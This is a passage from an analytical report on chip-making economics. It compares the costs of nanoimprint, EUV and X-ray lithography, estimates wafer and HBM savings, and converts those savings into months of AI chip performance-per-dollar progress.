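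Imprinting a level of wires and its vias together would be especially attractive here. Kioxia has etched such a structure across a whole wafer, with lines and spaces of 40 to 49 nm, and Canon and Tokyo Electron have been developing the process for advanced logic. Wider wires also survive small flaws better, because a 10 nm nick that could cut through most of a 12 nm wire would leave most of a 45 nm wire intact.

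A chip maker could therefore try imprinting today on a few middle wiring levels, preferably on small dies. At 0.03 killing flaws per square centimetre, one imprinted layer would ruin about 3% of 100 square millimetre dies and 21% of 800 square millimetre dies. On the largest AI processors, imprinting even these middle levels would probably lose more money in ruined dies than it saved in lithography, unless most of the flaws turned out to be harmless.

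To show that imprinting can handle critical layers, Canon or a customer would have to publish results for an irregular logic pattern with features of about 12 nm, printed over an EUV layer. The overlay error would need to be about 1.2 nm across whole wafers. Random and repeating defects together would have to add no more than about 0.002 chip-killing defects per square centimetre, at full speed and throughout the life of each template. The most convincing result would be a comparison like the one Intel has published for high-NA EUV, showing equal yields of working processors with and without the imprinted layer. For AI chips, those processors would also have to be large enough to fill the field.

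## How far could new lithography cut the cost of a wafer?

New lithography can make a wafer cheaper in two ways. It can lower the cost of lithography itself, and it can make some of the other steps unnecessary:

saving = (lithography's share of wafer cost × percentage cut in lithography cost) + share of any other steps that disappear

If lithography accounts for 35% of the cost of a wafer, halving its cost would make the wafer 17.5% cheaper, and free lithography would make it 35% cheaper. Avoiding steps such as deposition and etching can add a good deal to the saving, but only on layers that now need multipatterning.

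### Lithography's share

SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum* (2022) puts lithography at nearly a third of the cost of processing a 5 nm wafer. The figure includes machine depreciation, maintenance, electricity and staff. SemiAnalysis says it heavily "fudged" the numbers, so they differ from its real estimates, but that lithography is always the largest cost.

The share also depends on the shape of the chip. A die of 25 by 32 mm nearly fills the exposure field. One of 13.5 by 32 mm leaves almost half of it empty, because two don't fit side by side, so the machine has to scan 1.875 times as many fields. SemiAnalysis calculates that this adds $2,174 to the cost of a wafer, which implies a lithography cost of about $2,500 for the larger die:

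2,174 / 0.875 ≈ $2,485

That is 29% of the wafer's roughly $8,500 cost. SemiAnalysis chose the narrow die as a worst case. The largest AI processors use the field efficiently, so they have less to gain from cheaper lithography than badly shaped chips do.

In their 2023 article on pattern shaping, Patel and colleagues put lithography's share of the cost at about 35% for a 3 nm process, but they didn't list what that includes. Dylan Patel's more recent figure of 28% is for EUV alone.

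No one appears to have published lithography's share of the cost of a 2 nm wafer. *Wafer Fab Equipment Trends at 2nm* (Rao, 2025) puts lithography at nearly half of the cost of the factory's equipment, but a wafer's cost also includes resist, masks, electricity and wages. *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) also counts only equipment, and gives a share of 10 to 12% for flash memory.

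Rao's figure can be roughly converted into a share of wafer cost. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimates that a 2 nm factory processing 50,000 wafers a month costs about $28 billion, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. If three quarters of that goes on equipment, spread over five years, the equipment costs $7,000 per wafer. Lithography's share, nearly half of this, is about $3,300, or 22% of a wafer that costs $15,000 to make. Including resist, masks and staff would bring lithography's share closer to 30%.

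Chips are using more EUV layers, which pushes up lithography's share of wafer cost. Samsung uses 20 at 3 nm and a number in the high twenties at 2 nm, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024). ASML expects the average number of EUV exposures per advanced logic wafer to rise from 19–21 in 2025 to 25–30 in 2030 (Dassen, 2024, in *Business model and capital allocation strategy*). But other steps are also getting more expensive, and SemiAnalysis expected lithography's share to shrink as factories moved to the new type of transistor used at 2 nm. A share of 35% is therefore probably a high estimate.

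High-NA EUV may make a few layers much cheaper without cutting the cost of the whole wafer by much. Storms (2025) says it lowers patterning costs on critical layers by 20 to 35%, although IBM's figures suggest it saves money only where it replaces at least three exposures. Dassen expects four to six high-NA exposures per wafer by 2030 and counts each as two standard ones. Dylan Patel's estimate implies that a standard exposure accounts for 1.4% of a wafer's cost, so those layers would account for 11 to 17%. Even if Storms' figures are right, the wafer would cost only 2 to 6% less.

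### The cost of one exposure

The cost of exposing one layer across a whole wafer depends mainly on the machine and the mask:

cost = (price / years of use + yearly service) / wafers per year + mask price / wafers per mask

A reasonable estimate for the price of a standard EUV machine is $250 million. The recent average is $270 million, but that may include high-NA machines, which cost more. The calculation below spreads the $250 million over five years and assumes that the machine runs 90% of the time and costs $15 million a year to service.

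A realistic speed is harder to choose. ASML quotes 220 wafers an hour or more, while Dylan Patel assumes 75 for the machines now in factories. A speed of 150 is about halfway between them and gives 1.18 million exposures a year. Koch and Patel say an optical mask costs from $100,000 to more than $1 million, so the calculation uses $500,000, spread over 100,000 wafers:

(50,000,000 + 15,000,000) / 1,180,000 + 500,000 / 100,000 ≈ $60

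The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Cost of one EUV exposure |
|---|---|
| None | $60 |
| 220 wafers an hour | $42 |
| 75 wafers an hour | $115 |
| Machine costs $200 million, with service in proportion | $49 |
| Machine lasts ten years | $39 |
| Machine runs 80% of the time | $67 |
| Service costs twice as much | $73 |
| Mask prints only 10,000 wafers | $105 |

For AI chips, the speed at which a lithography tool processes wafers matters most to cost. The cost of the mask would matter as much for a chip made in small numbers, but Nvidia's chips take tens of thousands of wafers, so that cost is spread across all of them.

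EUV's users can lower its cost by running it faster, which makes it harder for other methods to undercut. Patel and Koch (2024), in *Intel's 14A Magic Bullet*, estimate that directed self-assembly, in which polymers arrange themselves into lines, could cut the dose of light by 50% or more. Early research at Intel points to a three- to fourfold reduction. If a high dose were all that limited a machine to 75 wafers an hour, halving the dose could bring the cost of an exposure from $115 down towards $60, before the cost of the extra chemicals and baking. But Patel and colleagues calculated in 2023 that lithography costs would eventually rise by up to 20% from their 3 nm level if ASML couldn't make its light source any stronger.

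### The same sum for imprinting

A four-station imprint machine priced at a tenth of an EUV machine would cost $25 million. If service costs scale with the price and the machine prints 100 wafers an hour, it would add about $8 to the cost of each wafer. The master template would add another $5 per wafer if it costs as much as an EUV mask and its copies print a total of 100,000 wafers.

The working templates are the uncertain part, because Resnick gives no price for them. The table assumes each one costs $10,000, including inspection, and uses three of the template lifetimes that Canon and its customers have reported.

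| Wafers printed before the template is replaced | Cost of one imprinted layer |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $18 |
| 325 | $44 |
| 50 | $213 |

Nothing else affects the cost of imprinting nearly as much as how long each template lasts. If the machine cost twice as much or ran at half the speed, the cost would rise only from $18 to $26. At $10,000 a template, imprinting is cheaper than a $60 EUV exposure if each template lasts for more than about 210 wafers. Canon's figure for template life is far above that, but its customers' figure is far below it. A template that lasted for only 50 wafers would have to cost less than about $2,300 for imprinting to be cheaper than EUV.

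Even if Canon is right about template life, the saving is small. Imprinting one layer for $18 instead of $60 saves $42, or 0.4% of the $10,000 it costs to make a 3 nm wafer. That saving would disappear if imprinting ruined one more working die in every 240. Imprinting five layers would save about 2%.

Removing a whole round of patterning would save more. Applied Materials' figures, quoted in Patel and colleagues' article on pattern shaping, are $70 per wafer in running costs and $350 million of equipment for a factory that starts 100,000 wafers a month:

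70 + 350,000,000 / (100,000 × 60) ≈ $128

At 150 wafers an hour, a factory of that size needs about one EUV machine per layer. An EUV machine cost nearly $170 million at the time, about half of the equipment cost. The rest was for steps such as deposition, etching and inspection. An imprint that replaced two rounds of patterning would eliminate one set of those costs.

### From $60 to 35%

A cost of $60 per exposure seems too low to match the published shares of wafer cost. Tom's Hardware gives a price of about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer. If the manufacturer keeps half of that as gross margin, the wafer costs $10,000 to make. Twenty EUV exposures at $60 each come to $1,200, or 12% of that cost. Dylan Patel's figure of 28% would be $2,800, or $140 per exposure.

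Slower machines would explain much of the gap. At 75 wafers an hour, 20 exposures cost $2,300, or 23% of the wafer's cost. Patel and colleagues also seem to assume a slow machine. They say that one EUV machine can produce more than $650 million of finished wafers a year. At $20,000 a wafer and 20 exposures each, that is about 650,000 exposures a year, or 82 an hour when the machine is running.

The 28% may also include more than the exposure. Updating Applied's figures for today's $250 million machine gives a cost of about $142 for a full round of EUV patterning, almost exactly what Patel's share implies. The match could be a coincidence, since Applied's other figures are from 2023.

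The remaining 7 percentage points of the 35% would cover the 50 or so layers that a 3 nm factory prints with DUV, at about $14 each, which is plausible. ASML's non-EUV machines sold for an average of $46 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At 200 wafers an hour and with the other assumptions unchanged, such a machine costs about $8 per exposure, which leaves $6 for masks, resist and staff.

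The machines and EUV masks therefore account for 16 to 27% of the cost of a 3 nm wafer, depending on how fast the EUV machines run. To save the full 35%, a new method would also have to eliminate the resist, the coating equipment and the people who run them.

### Where 25% comes from, and what 50% would take

SemiAnalysis modelled how Substrate's X-ray machine would affect the cost of a wafer made with a 5 nm-class process. Patel and colleagues report that the wafer would cost 25% less under the most favourable assumptions, and they expect a similar saving at 2 nm. If lithography is a third of the wafer's cost, saving 25% would mean eliminating three quarters of the lithography cost, or a smaller part of it along with some of the cost of deposition and etching.

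A rough calculation for 2 nm gives a smaller saving. Suppose a wafer costs $15,000 to make and needs 28 EUV exposures, and Substrate's machine costs $40 million and is as fast as an EUV machine. One X-ray exposure would then cost about $14. If single exposures made ten rounds of patterning unnecessary, at $128 each, and the other 18 exposures became $46 cheaper, the total saving would be about $2,100:

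10 × 128 + 18 × 46 ≈ $2,100

That saving is 14% of the wafer's cost. If both machines ran at 75 wafers an hour, the saving would be about 20%, because an EUV machine costs more per wafer when it runs slowly. SemiAnalysis's 25% therefore seems a sensible upper limit rather than a forecast.

Substrate also plans to replace DUV machines, but that would save little on layers that need only one exposure, because a $40 million X-ray machine costs nearly as much as ASML's average non-EUV machine. Even that small saving would require the X-ray machine to be as fast as the DUV machine it replaces.

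Substrate's own claims imply savings of 50%, 67% or 90%, depending on the version of the claim and the baseline. The table shows how much every other cost would have to fall for a wafer to become that much cheaper, assuming lithography now accounts for 35% of a wafer's cost.

| Saving on the whole wafer | Fall in all other costs if lithography were free | Fall in all other costs if lithography became 75% cheaper |
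|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 37% |
| 67% | 49% | 62% |
| 90% | 85% | 98% |

Eliminating multipatterning would account for some of this fall in cost, but not nearly enough to support the larger claims. Substrate would also need much cheaper deposition, etching, inspection, materials, buildings and labour. It plans to develop a complete manufacturing process, buying standard equipment where it can and inventing the rest. Substrate is unlikely to pay less for standard equipment than TSMC, which buys far more of it.

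Patel and colleagues list several problems that better exposure can't solve. Deep, narrow trenches are difficult to etch however well the factory prints them, because it is hard for ions to reach the bottom and for waste to get out. Etching can also roughen a line that was smooth in the resist, and high temperatures in earlier steps can distort the wafer in ways that a lithography machine can't fully correct.

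Higher yield could add to the saving. If simpler patterning cut the 0.09 fatal defects per square centimetre in the earlier example by a tenth, a wafer of 800 square millimetre dies would yield about 7% more working dies. But a new method could just as easily add defects while engineers are still learning to use it.

### Cost and price

A wafer's price can change even when the cost of making it doesn't. In SemiAnalysis' example, a 5 nm wafer sells for $17,000 and costs about half that to make. The table compares reported prices with the cost of building a factory that can make 50,000 wafers a month. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) gives the 5 nm factory cost and the upper 2 nm figure, and the others come from IBS. The last column spreads each factory's cost over five years of full production.

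| Process | Wafer price | Cost of the factory | Factory cost per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | $15,000–17,000 | $16 billion | $5,300 |
| 3 nm | About $20,000 | $20 billion | $6,700 |
| 2 nm | $25,000–30,000 | $28–30 billion | $9,300–10,000 |

The wafer prices are uncertain. The $15,000 price for 5 nm and the reported $30,000 price for 2 nm come from *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* (Tom's Hardware), which warns that its source is unofficial and that large customers pay less. IBS had already forecast $30,000 for 2 nm, while another projection put it at $25,000.

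The extra EUV machines that IBS cites to explain the higher cost of a 2 nm factory account for only $1 billion to $2 billion of the $8 billion increase. Eight more EUV layers on 50,000 wafers a month come to 4.8 million exposures a year. That takes four more machines at 150 wafers an hour or eight at 75, and each machine costs $250 million. Bajarin offers a better explanation, that manufacturers can reuse less of their equipment. They could reuse 60 to 70% of it at the last major transition, but can reuse much less at the newest processes, which have a different transistor and supply power from the back of the wafer. New lithography would do little to let them reuse more.

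TSMC can also raise prices on a process it already runs, even if its own costs don't rise. Wccftech reports that 2 nm wafers will cost only 10 to 20% more than 3 nm wafers because TSMC is raising the price of the 3 nm ones. At $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, a 3 nm wafer would cost customers $25,000 to $27,000, up from about $20,000.

In its $100,000 baseline, Substrate assumes that wafer prices will rise much faster than they have so far. From the start of 5 nm production in 2020 to the start of 2 nm production in late 2025, the price of a leading-edge wafer rose by 12 to 15% a year. At that rate, a $30,000 wafer would cost $53,000 to $60,000 by 2030. To reach $100,000 by then, its price would have to rise by 27% a year.

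Substrate's $10,000 target may be less radical than it sounds. If TSMC's gross margin on a $30,000 wafer is 50%, the wafer costs $15,000 to make, and Substrate could reach $10,000 by making it for a third less and selling it at cost. Three quarters of the price cut would then come from giving up TSMC's margin and a quarter from cheaper manufacturing. SemiAnalysis' favourable estimate of a 25% saving would bring the manufacturing cost to $11,250, and a company that wanted TSMC's margin would charge $22,500.

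### The cost of a transistor

For decades, each new process made wafers more expensive but put so many more transistors on them that each transistor became cheaper. Bajarin says the cost per transistor had flattened before 2 nm and is now rising. He estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 at 5 nm and will cost about $11 on A16, the TSMC process that follows 2 nm. He considers anything from the high single digits to the low teens plausible for A16, and is more confident that the cost will rise than he is about the exact figure.

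His estimate depends on wafer prices, yield and the number of transistors that fit on a die. Some of the increase may therefore be TSMC's profit. The step from 3 nm to 2 nm shows how much this matters. Tom's Hardware puts the gain in transistor density at about 15%. If the wafer price rises from $20,000 to $30,000, each transistor becomes about 30% more expensive, before any difference in yield:

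1.5 / 1.15 ≈ 1.30

If a 2 nm wafer costs only 10 to 20% more than a 3 nm one, as Wccftech reports, the price per transistor barely changes, but only because older transistors have also become more expensive.

A 25% cut in wafer prices would lower Bajarin's $11 to about $8.25, still well above the 5 nm figure of $5.40. Getting back to that figure would take a 51% cut, slightly more than Substrate's more modest claim.

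Cheaper lithography could also let designers fit more transistors on each wafer. Factories now space out some wires because printing them closer together would take too many exposures. Patel and colleagues think a cheap machine with high-NA resolution would remove this limit and could print a 1 nm-generation process, with metal lines 20 nm apart, in single exposures. Materials and electrical resistance, which rises as wires get thinner, would then limit how closely designers could pack the circuits. A 25% cheaper wafer with 15% more transistors would reduce Bajarin's $11 to about $7.20.

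## Could imprinting make memory cheaper?

Imprinting has a better chance in memory than in processors, because memory chips can tolerate flaws that would ruin a processor. Memory is also the most expensive component of an AI chip, so a saving there would matter more. The two main kinds of memory are flash and DRAM. Flash keeps its data without power, and data centres use it for storage. DRAM is much faster, and HBM, the memory that sits beside the processor, consists of stacked DRAM dies. Kioxia, which has worked on imprinting the longest, makes flash, so even complete success there would not make HBM cheaper.

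### Spare rows and columns

Most of a DRAM die is a grid of memory cells, which sit where two sets of wires cross. Wires in one direction select a row of cells, and wires in the other direction read them. Designers add spare rows and columns. If a test finds a faulty cell, the factory sets tiny fuses that redirect requests for its row or column to a spare.

The effect on yield is dramatic. Suppose a die has λ flaws on average (its area multiplied by the defect density) and the factory can repair up to k of them:

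Y = exp(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λᵏ/k!)

With one flaw per square centimetre, a 100 square millimetre die has one flaw on average. Without spares, 37% of dies would work. If the factory could repair up to four flaws on each die, 99.6% would work.

Spares help only inside the grid. The circuits around it, which decode addresses and amplify signals, usually have no such backup. If they took up 30% of the die, one flaw per square centimetre would still ruin about a quarter of the dies:

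1 − exp(−0.3) ≈ 26%

At the 0.03 flaws per square centimetre in Canon's recent tests, the loss would be under 1%, against 21% for a large processor.

Memory dies are also small. Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* describes a flash chip that stores 2 terabits at 37.6 gigabits per square millimetre, so its area is about 54 square millimetres. Around 15 of these would fit in one imprint field, so one damaged spot on the template would spoil at most one die in 15.

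Small dies make the edge of the wafer more important. A field that the edge cuts off has no room for a large processor but may still contain several whole memory dies. Engineers at Canon call these partial fields a critical problem because a rectangular template doesn't make stable contact near the edge of a round wafer.

Memory patterns are also easier to imprint because they consist largely of parallel lines and regular rows of holes. Flash tolerates larger overlay errors than processors do, and Bits&Chips (2023) said that 3D flash, which stacks its cells in layers, was quite possibly imprinting's best way into chip-making. DRAM tolerates less error than flash, and its critical layers need about the best overlay accuracy Canon has shown.

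### What the memory makers have done

Kioxia was part of Toshiba when the work began. Toshiba announced in 2016 that it would use imprinting to make flash, and Canon hoped for mass production by 2019, according to Asia Times' *Canon on cusp of nanoimprint chip-making revolution* (2022). In *Updates of nanoimprint lithography for production and applications for next generation memory* (2018), Toshiba reported working devices with features below 20 nm and called the imprint machine in its chip factory "ready for production". Canon's *Nanoimprint opens a new door to the future of digital society*, from about the same time, describes tests for mass production at Toshiba's Yokkaichi plant.

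In November 2022 the equipment at Yokkaichi was still not mass-producing chips, and Asia Times gave 2025 as the reported new date for mass production.

In 2022 Kioxia reported lines with a half-pitch of 14 nm from a single imprint. It could align an imprint to within 2 nm, but the alignment marks on such a fine template gave a weak signal, so it began making the marks in a separate process. A year later, Kioxia's *Fabrication of Dual Damascene structure with Nanoimprint lithography and Dry-etching* described etching wires and vias together from a single imprint.

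Pattern flaws are still imprinting's main problem, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *微細加工・ヘテロ集積* (2025), although careful control of particles has brought flaws down to 0.01 per square centimetre or less. The report also says Kioxia was studying how cleaning wafers reduces damage from particles.

Kioxia does not appear to have confirmed volume production with imprinting. DNP (2026), which makes the templates, told investors in July 2026 that it expected nanoimprint to enter mass production during its 2026 to 2028 financial years, a period that ends in March 2029. Canon says customers are making "final adjustments" to their production lines. Canon's statement is encouraging, although Toshiba sounded just as close to production in 2018.

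Kioxia may also need imprinting less than Toshiba did. Flash makers used to fit more bits on a wafer by printing finer lines, but now they mainly stack more layers of cells. Kioxia's newest flash has 332 layers. In 2018 Toshiba's engineers were already looking to storage-class memory, which falls between flash and DRAM in speed, for the next round of shrinking. It never found a large market.

SK Hynix worked with Toshiba for about a year to reduce flaws. Hatano, Kobayashi and colleagues traced collapsed lines to places where the resist had not filled the template (*NIL defect performance toward high volume mass production*, 2016). In 2023 the South Korean outlet ChosunBiz reported that SK Hynix was testing imprint equipment for commercial production of 3D flash. The company denied that it would use the equipment for production in 2025 (Fan, *SK Hynix denies using NIL equipment for 3D NAND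 production in 2025*). It does not appear to have announced any production use since.

Micron's work is the most relevant to HBM because it concerns DRAM. In a 2024 talk, Micron engineer Iwaki proposed using imprinting for the less demanding layers and EUV for the finest. According to SPIE, he said imprinting already met the general overlay requirement at a 40 nm pitch, the tightest he was considering, but Micron still had to verify the number of flaws.

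Iwaki also described faults in the printed structures. Rough edges left voids in the silicon, which filled with metal during a later step, and some features looked as if they had burst. He thought misalignment and tight margins between layers caused these faults. They occurred at only a few places in a typical layout, and he expected adding features to the design would reduce or remove them.

Micron still had problems with flaws and template life a year later, and Koch and Patel say that Micron and Kioxia repeat the same complaints at each conference. Both companies have also suggested that features below 20 nm need double patterning on the template, because electron-beam writing leaves the edges too rough. Canon's alignment marks also add to the cost because they take up wafer area that could hold memory.

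Micron does not appear to have put imprinting into production either. All three companies have tested it, some for a decade, and none has publicly confirmed selling memory made this way.

### How much a DRAM wafer could save

Lithography made up 10 to 12% of equipment spending in a flash factory in 2022. Patel and Ahmad expected that share to drop below 10% later in the decade, because adding layers of cells mostly takes more deposition and etching. Asia Times mentions a theoretical 40% cut in "overall processing costs" from imprinting, but that can't apply to a whole flash wafer. If it applies to lithography alone, it would save 4 to 5% of the equipment cost.

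No one appears to have published a comparable figure for DRAM. Dylan Patel estimates that EUV alone accounts for a percentage in the teens of a DRAM wafer's cost. DUV adds to that cost, and it still prints most of the core memory layers in HBM, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Memory makers use EUV mainly for the circuits around the cells.

Patel's calculations imply four to five EUV passes per DRAM wafer. If a pass costs $60 to $142, as estimated earlier, and EUV is 15% of the cost of making the wafer, the wafer costs roughly $1,800 to $4,300 to make. The calculations below use $3,000. Thirty DUV exposures at $14 each would account for another 14% of that, bringing lithography to nearly 30% of the cost.

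On the layers Micron has in mind, imprinting would compete with DUV double patterning, because a 40 nm pitch is too fine for a single DUV exposure. Two exposures cost about $28. The extra deposition, etching and inspection might cost another $40, judging by Applied Materials' figures for a round of EUV patterning. An imprint costs about $18 if a $10,000 template prints 2,000 wafers, so it would save about $50 on each layer:

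2 × 14 + 40 − 18 = $50

Most of the saving comes from skipping the extra steps, but it also depends on how long each template lasts. A template would have to last about 180 wafers to break even with DUV. Customers report about 50, and at that lifetime an imprinted layer would cost three times as much as the DUV version.

The next table shows how much this would save on HBM if DRAM wafers make up three quarters of the cost of a finished stack. That share is a guess, because memory makers don't publish it.

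| What imprinting achieves | Saving on a DRAM wafer | Saving on an HBM stack |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces double patterning on five layers | 8% | 6% |
| Replaces double patterning on ten layers | 17% | 13% |
| Makes all lithography free and removes ten extra rounds of steps | 43% | 33% |

The last row is a theoretical upper limit, since it would require imprinting to print every layer, including those that now use EUV, at no cost. The first row is a more realistic target for the next few years, but even that assumes Canon's figure for template life and no loss of yield.

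The saving would be small compared with the price of a GPU. At Bernstein's pre-increase HBM price of $16.63 per GB, a 50% gross margin would mean a manufacturing cost of about $8.30 per GB, so a 6% saving would be worth about 50 cents per GB. For a Rubin GPU with 288 GB, that is about $144, or 0.3% of the GPU's $55,000 price. The theoretical maximum saving would be about $790, or 1.4%.

### Why HBM costs so much

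HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. Each die needs thousands of copper-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, to carry signals up and down the stack, and a very wide connection to the processor. These take up space that could otherwise hold memory cells. Some dies are also lost in stacks that don't work. A cheaper wafer would therefore save about three times as many dollars per gigabyte in HBM as in ordinary DRAM, though the percentage saved would be no larger.

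To build a stack, the factory thins the DRAM dies, places 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base die and bonds them together. It tests the dies first, but bonding can fail, and one bad joint can scrap the whole stack. If each die bonds successfully with probability p, a stack of n dies works with probability pⁿ:

| Success rate for each die | Stacks of 12 that work | Stacks of 16 that work |
|---|---|---|
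| 99% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 54% | 44% |

Raising the success rate from 98% to 99% would make each working stack of 12 about 11% cheaper. That saving is nearly twice what imprinting five layers would achieve, and the higher success rate would also produce more HBM from the same wafers without a new kind of lithography. Repairs after bonding can save some stacks, so real yields may be better than this simple formula predicts, but this difference is a reason a memory maker might put its best engineers on bonding first.

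Taller stacks make this more urgent. At a 98% success rate, going from 12 dies to 16 lowers the yield by about six percentage points, and each failure wastes four more dies.

### Stacking the cells themselves

Three-dimensional DRAM would stack memory cells inside each die, as flash does. In today's DRAM, each cell's capacitor, which stores the charge, stands upright beside its transistor, so manufacturers have to shrink both to fit more cells on a wafer. In the leading 3D designs, the capacitor lies on its side, and the factory builds many layers of cells.

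The maker could then add bits by adding layers instead of printing finer lines. If a cell lying on its side took up ten times the area of today's cell, a wafer with 100 layers would still hold ten times as many bits. If the number of exposures stayed the same, each bit would need only a tenth as much lithography.

The expensive steps in making 3D DRAM would be depositing the layers evenly and etching deep, narrow holes through all of them. Lithography's share of the cost could then fall towards its share in flash. How far it would fall is disputed, as Patel and Ahmad disagreed with ASML about how much lithography 3D DRAM will need.

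Looser patterns would suit imprinting, but also older optical machines. Canon's new 248 nm scanner can handle wafers that bow by up to 700 micrometres, according to IT之家. This is useful for 3D memory, whose thick stacks of films bend the wafer.

Dylan Patel expects 3D DRAM to arrive around the end of the decade. If he is right, a memory maker that adopted imprinting for DRAM in 2028 might have only a few years to recover the cost of developing the process before it needed a different one. It would have more time if 3D DRAM were delayed.

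### Would the price fall?

Memory prices rose so steeply in 2026 that a 6% cut in manufacturing cost would have been hardly noticeable. In May, Nikon, which buys memory for its products, said in its *Q&A of Financial Results for the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) that DRAM prices had increased severalfold. DNP said orders for its display parts fell because some phone makers couldn't get enough memory.

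The contract prices that large buyers negotiate with memory makers are harder to find. Borecraft's *Kioxia ramps 332-layer NAND as Samsung and SK Hynix pull back* says contract prices for flash rose by 70 to 75% in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The blog post was drafted with AI assistance, so the figure is weak evidence, but it fits buyers' reports.

Bernstein forecasts that HBM will cost about $31 more per GB in 2027, roughly 60 times the 50 cents that imprinting five layers might save.

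The price of HBM has little to do with its manufacturing cost. For each extra gigabyte of HBM a memory maker produces, it can make about three fewer gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. If DRAM sold for $10 per GB, HBM would have to sell for about $30 per GB, plus the extra cost of stacking, to be worth making. Cheaper lithography wouldn't change this, because both products are made from the same wafers and a shortage of either raises the price of the other.

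Producing more wafers would lower the price of memory, and memory makers are trying to do so. Canon (2026) reported that customers had become much more willing to invest in lithography equipment for memory. But imprint machines would take up factory space, which memory makers will be short of until about 2028.

Buyers would be more likely to benefit once the shortage ended. Memory has a history of gluts as well as shortages, and in a glut the makers compete until prices approach their costs or fall below them, as in 2023. A saving shared by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would then reach Nvidia and its customers. But if only Micron used imprinting, it could charge the same as its rivals and keep most of the saving.

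## How much progress would a saving buy, and when?

AI chips become better value every year, even without cheaper ways to print them. A saving from new lithography would come only once. One way to judge its size is by how long buyers would otherwise have waited for the same gain from ordinary progress. When the saving arrives also matters, because new lithography has taken decades to reach production, while some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers as early as 2027.

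### The yearly trend

Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the chips sold, across 24 models, and divides it by what buyers paid for them in 2025 dollars:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

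Epoch AI's measure gives more weight to chips that sell well. Performance is the peak speed on each chip's specification sheet, and price covers the chip or its module but not the server or the data centre. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, and Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. This makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

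The data cover only 12 quarters, so the rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, and the first and last quarters on their own imply about 40%. Progress also came in spurts. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went on Nvidia's H100, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. A longer comparison gives some reassurance. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, which also works out at 49% a year:

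37^(1/9) ≈ 1.49

Cheaper wafers don't explain the latest spurt, because the H100 and Blackwell use the same manufacturing process. Figures from the AI commentator Vladimir Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), help to show what does. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A Blackwell GPU performs about 2,500 trillion, but it has two logic dies instead of one, so each die does 25% more. Epoch AI's data put Blackwell's GB200 at 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar. A buyer must therefore be paying about 1.42 times as much for twice as many dies:

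2 × 1.25 / 1.76 ≈ 1.42

So better design accounts for a gain of about 25%. The rest, about 40%, came from Nvidia charging less for each die.

Shorter number formats add little to the trend. AI chips work faster when they use fewer bits for each number, but Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones therefore scores the same in both formats. A new format raises the measure only if speed rises by a larger factor than the number of bits falls, for example if speed triples when the bits are halved. AI companies that moved to shorter formats gained more than 49% a year.

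Lithography has mattered more over longer periods, though mainly by fitting more transistors on a wafer. A commenter replying to Nesov estimated that, with the number format held constant, computing power per square millimetre of silicon had been growing by about 35% a year, with about 25% coming from denser transistors and 10% from Nvidia's designs. If he is right, a machine that prints finer features could contribute more to this trend than one that prints today's features more cheaply.

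### From savings to months

If the price of compute falls once by a fraction s, each dollar buys 1/(1 − s) times as much. Ordinary progress would have taken this long to produce the same gain:

years = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(1.49)

The table also uses the two ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval.

| Fall in the price of a chip | Trend of 36% a year | Trend of 49% a year | Trend of 66% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
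| 0.8% | 10 days | 7 days | 6 days |
| 3% | 5 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 25% | 11 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 60% | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |

If logic dies were free, the price of a B200 would fall by 3%, which is worth about a month of progress. SemiAnalysis's best case for Substrate is a 25% saving on the wafer. At today's chip prices, that would take 0.8% off the price of a B200, worth about a week of progress. If Nvidia sold the chip for what it costs to produce, the same saving would be worth about six weeks. It would be worth nine months only if memory, packaging and Nvidia's margin also fell by a quarter.

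Extra output could be worth more than the saving. During a shortage of EUV machines, a method that replaced four of the 20 EUV passes on each 3 nm wafer could allow about 12% more chips, provided nothing else was in short supply. That equals more than three months of progress at the trend rate.

A one-time saving is equivalent to more years of ordinary progress when that progress is slow. If performance per dollar rose by only 20% a year, a 25% fall in price would equal 19 months of progress, and a 60% fall would equal five years.

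### What happens when spending stops growing

Nesov expects compute to grow much more slowly from about 2029. By his figures, the computing power of the largest training system grows about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55 times a year. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 A100 chips in 2022. By 2024 the largest systems had about 100,000 H100s, and he expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026.

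Most of that growth comes from spending, which he estimates has been growing by a factor of 2.35 a year. If that continued, one training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considers $140 billion just about plausible, but thinks $770 billion is probably impossible unless AI has become far more capable by then.

Once spending levels off, only the improvement in performance per dollar remains. Nesov puts this at about 1.4 times a year, based on an earlier Epoch AI estimate. His own figures for complete systems, including buildings and networks, give nearly the same rate. He calculates that training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that another 2,000-fold increase would then take until about 2050:

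ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years

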